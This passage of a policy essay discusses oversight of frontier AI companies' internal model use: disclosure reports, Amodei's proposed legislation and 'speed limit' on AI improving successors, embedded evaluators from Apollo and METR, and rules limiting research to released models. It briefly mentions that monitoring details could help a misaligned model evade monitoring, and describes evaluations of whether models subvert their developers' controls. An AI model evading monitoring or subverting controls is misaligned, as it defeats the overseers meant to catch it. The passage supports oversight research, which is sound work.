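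### What a report should contain

California and New York already require summaries of the risk from internal use, but their laws leave much of the content to the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list 15 questions a developer should answer. They consider four the most useful for the least burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
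- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

An answer to the second question would help settle how far ahead unreleased models are.

Charnock and colleagues consider a model internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. This includes public models that staff use for such tasks, but not experimental models that are only the subject of research. OpenAI's research model probably would have counted, because a few staff used it for internal research.

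Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A change could count as significant if it undermined the company's last published argument that its internal use is safe. When little had changed, the report could be short. Companies would still have to notice significant changes themselves, and frequent updates could bring back the rush that a fixed schedule was meant to avoid.

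Charnock and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. That is reasonable for most of the list, but some facts are sensitive even in summary. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. Details of a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade that monitoring.

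They do not estimate the staff time required, but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

The bigger weakness is that outsiders could not easily check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. California's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its controls gives some reason to doubt this. If it is true, the written record helped the state sue but did not make the company's statements accurate. Required disclosure can also discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely.

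### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei proposed a law in November that would require much more than disclosure. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that a company would have to assess the risks every time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control.

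The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The FDA can similarly stop a drug trial before the company has anything to sell. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

The first assessment would have to rely on forecasts, the behaviour of any model the run starts from, and the developer's security and containment, because there is no new model to test at the start of a run. The developer can also still improve these easily at that point. A later assessment, before internal deployment, could use test results.

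Amodei's trigger is the only one of the four that could cover a large experiment from its first day, but it is unclear what counts as a "new frontier model". In an earlier framework from June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. Under that framework, an experiment expected to match the company's flagship model should need an assessment. A small branch of an existing model is harder to classify. A company could produce a dangerous model through post-training without a new assessment if no branch counts as new, but if every branch counts, a team that gives AI agents ten ideas to try might need ten assessments. Using a single plan for a family of experiments, as in drug trials, would avoid most of that work.

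Another principle is a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposed that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 index points a year, 14 days corresponds to about 1 point of progress, 60 days to about 5 and 90 days to about 7. The longer waits would therefore use up roughly all of the average lead Anthropic's internal models have had over its public ones.

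The speed limit would not affect an experimental model that only matched the flagship, and it would not stop anyone from training or testing a stronger one. Amodei's fifth principle is that legislation should also moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry. That could affect experiments more directly, depending on the method.

Large companies have an interest in rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, so a law proposed by one of them deserves some suspicion. Amodei's plan makes regulatory capture less of a worry by letting states pass stricter laws in most areas and by not protecting companies that comply with the federal law from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both provisions, although he considers Anthropic's idea of responsible practice "woefully inadequate". The plan would also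 spare small companies if it keeps the spending thresholds from June. The remaining danger is that regulators would depend on the largest companies for expertise and information.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". OpenAI's leaders were more receptive, at least to the general idea. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass people on the day Amodei published his essay. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

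### Embedded evaluators

Amodei would also require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. They could help oversee experimental runs because they can ask what is running and inspect it without first deciding whether it legally counts as a deployed model.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that embedded assessments start immediately and cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. They should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. Sensitive material could stay on the company's systems, which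 would protect trade secrets better than sending documents or models outside.

Evaluators who cover GovAI's three subjects could still miss an experiment, because a model with no agents in regular use might attract little attention. Access to a complete list of training runs would solve this by letting evaluators select the largest or strangest runs for closer study instead of relying on the company to choose.

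There is already good evidence that a few outsiders can find important gaps. In a three-week review, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which METR's David Rein found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Under one agreement, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company, examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. They will check whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. These questions match four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to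 continue safely, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026).

OpenAI and Apollo agreed in advance on limits to the access, though Apollo may describe those limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The criticism matters for experiments because limited access could easily exclude the projects a company considers most secret.

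AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out conditions for independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and a frontier company should not own them or do other significant business with them. No payment may depend on what they find. The signatories also want several evaluator organisations at each company, free to disagree publicly. Editorial control is less useful if the company can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October study.

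There may not be enough evaluators for these checks. Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months of work, to be divided among training, tests and internal use at a company that runs a huge number of experiments. A legal deadline could make the shortage worse. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers criticised a framework that would require a federal agency to test models before release but let developers proceed if the agency missed its deadline. Such a requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools. The reviewers thought a government-run assessment could be faster than creating a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

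Evaluators also need influence over decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs in May and June, but the tests continued. An outside evaluator without the power to stop the tests might have done no better.

### Delaying release and restricting research

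Checks that delay a release without slowing research can widen the gap between internal and public models, as the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns. If training continued at Anthropic's recent pace, each month of delay would add about 2.4 points to the internal lead, and a three-month delay could increase it from 5 points to about 12. The company would then be building its next models with tools far better than any that outside researchers could study.

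Training-run assessments and periodic reports largely avoid this problem because releases don't have to wait for them. Amodei's plan could cause or prevent it, depending on what the government blocks. Blocking only the release would widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. Blocking further training or research use as well would slow the company's progress. Officials may find it easier to block a release, which everyone can see, than to interrupt an experiment whose importance only the company understands.

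Brinton proposed the opposite remedy, letting companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Patel's version would also require 90 days of public use first. Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March and either releases it on 1 May or keeps it in-house:

| Rule | First research use if released on 1 May | First research use if never released |
|---|---|---|
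| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait | 15 March | 15 March |
| Amodei's proposal, 60 days | 30 April | 30 April |
| Amodei's proposal, 90 days | 30 May | 30 May |
| Brinton's proposal | 1 May | Never |
| Patel's proposal | 30 July | Never |

Brinton's released-models rule and Amodei's 60-day wait have almost the same effect on a model that reaches the public in two months. They differ for a model that the company keeps internal. Amodei's rule lets the company keep a powerful research tool to itself once the wait is over, while Brinton's gives it a strong reason to release the tool.

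Brinton's rule would give companies an incentive to release models sooner, which could be dangerous. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, the rule would have forced it to either stop using the model for research or release it sooner. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether access for a few approved customers counted as public release. If it did, a company could satisfy the rule with very little outside scrutiny.

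The released-models rule would restrict what happens after an experiment, but it would not make the experiment safer. Researchers would still have to run an unreleased model to study it, as OpenAI was doing in July. They could not use it to write code for the next flagship or, on a strict reading, to teach a smaller model that the company planned to sell. A strict ban would also prevent safety teams from using their best model to monitor other agents or look for flaws in training. Exempting safety work would allow these uses, but the company would have to separate safety work from research that makes models more capable, and the same experiment often serves both purposes.
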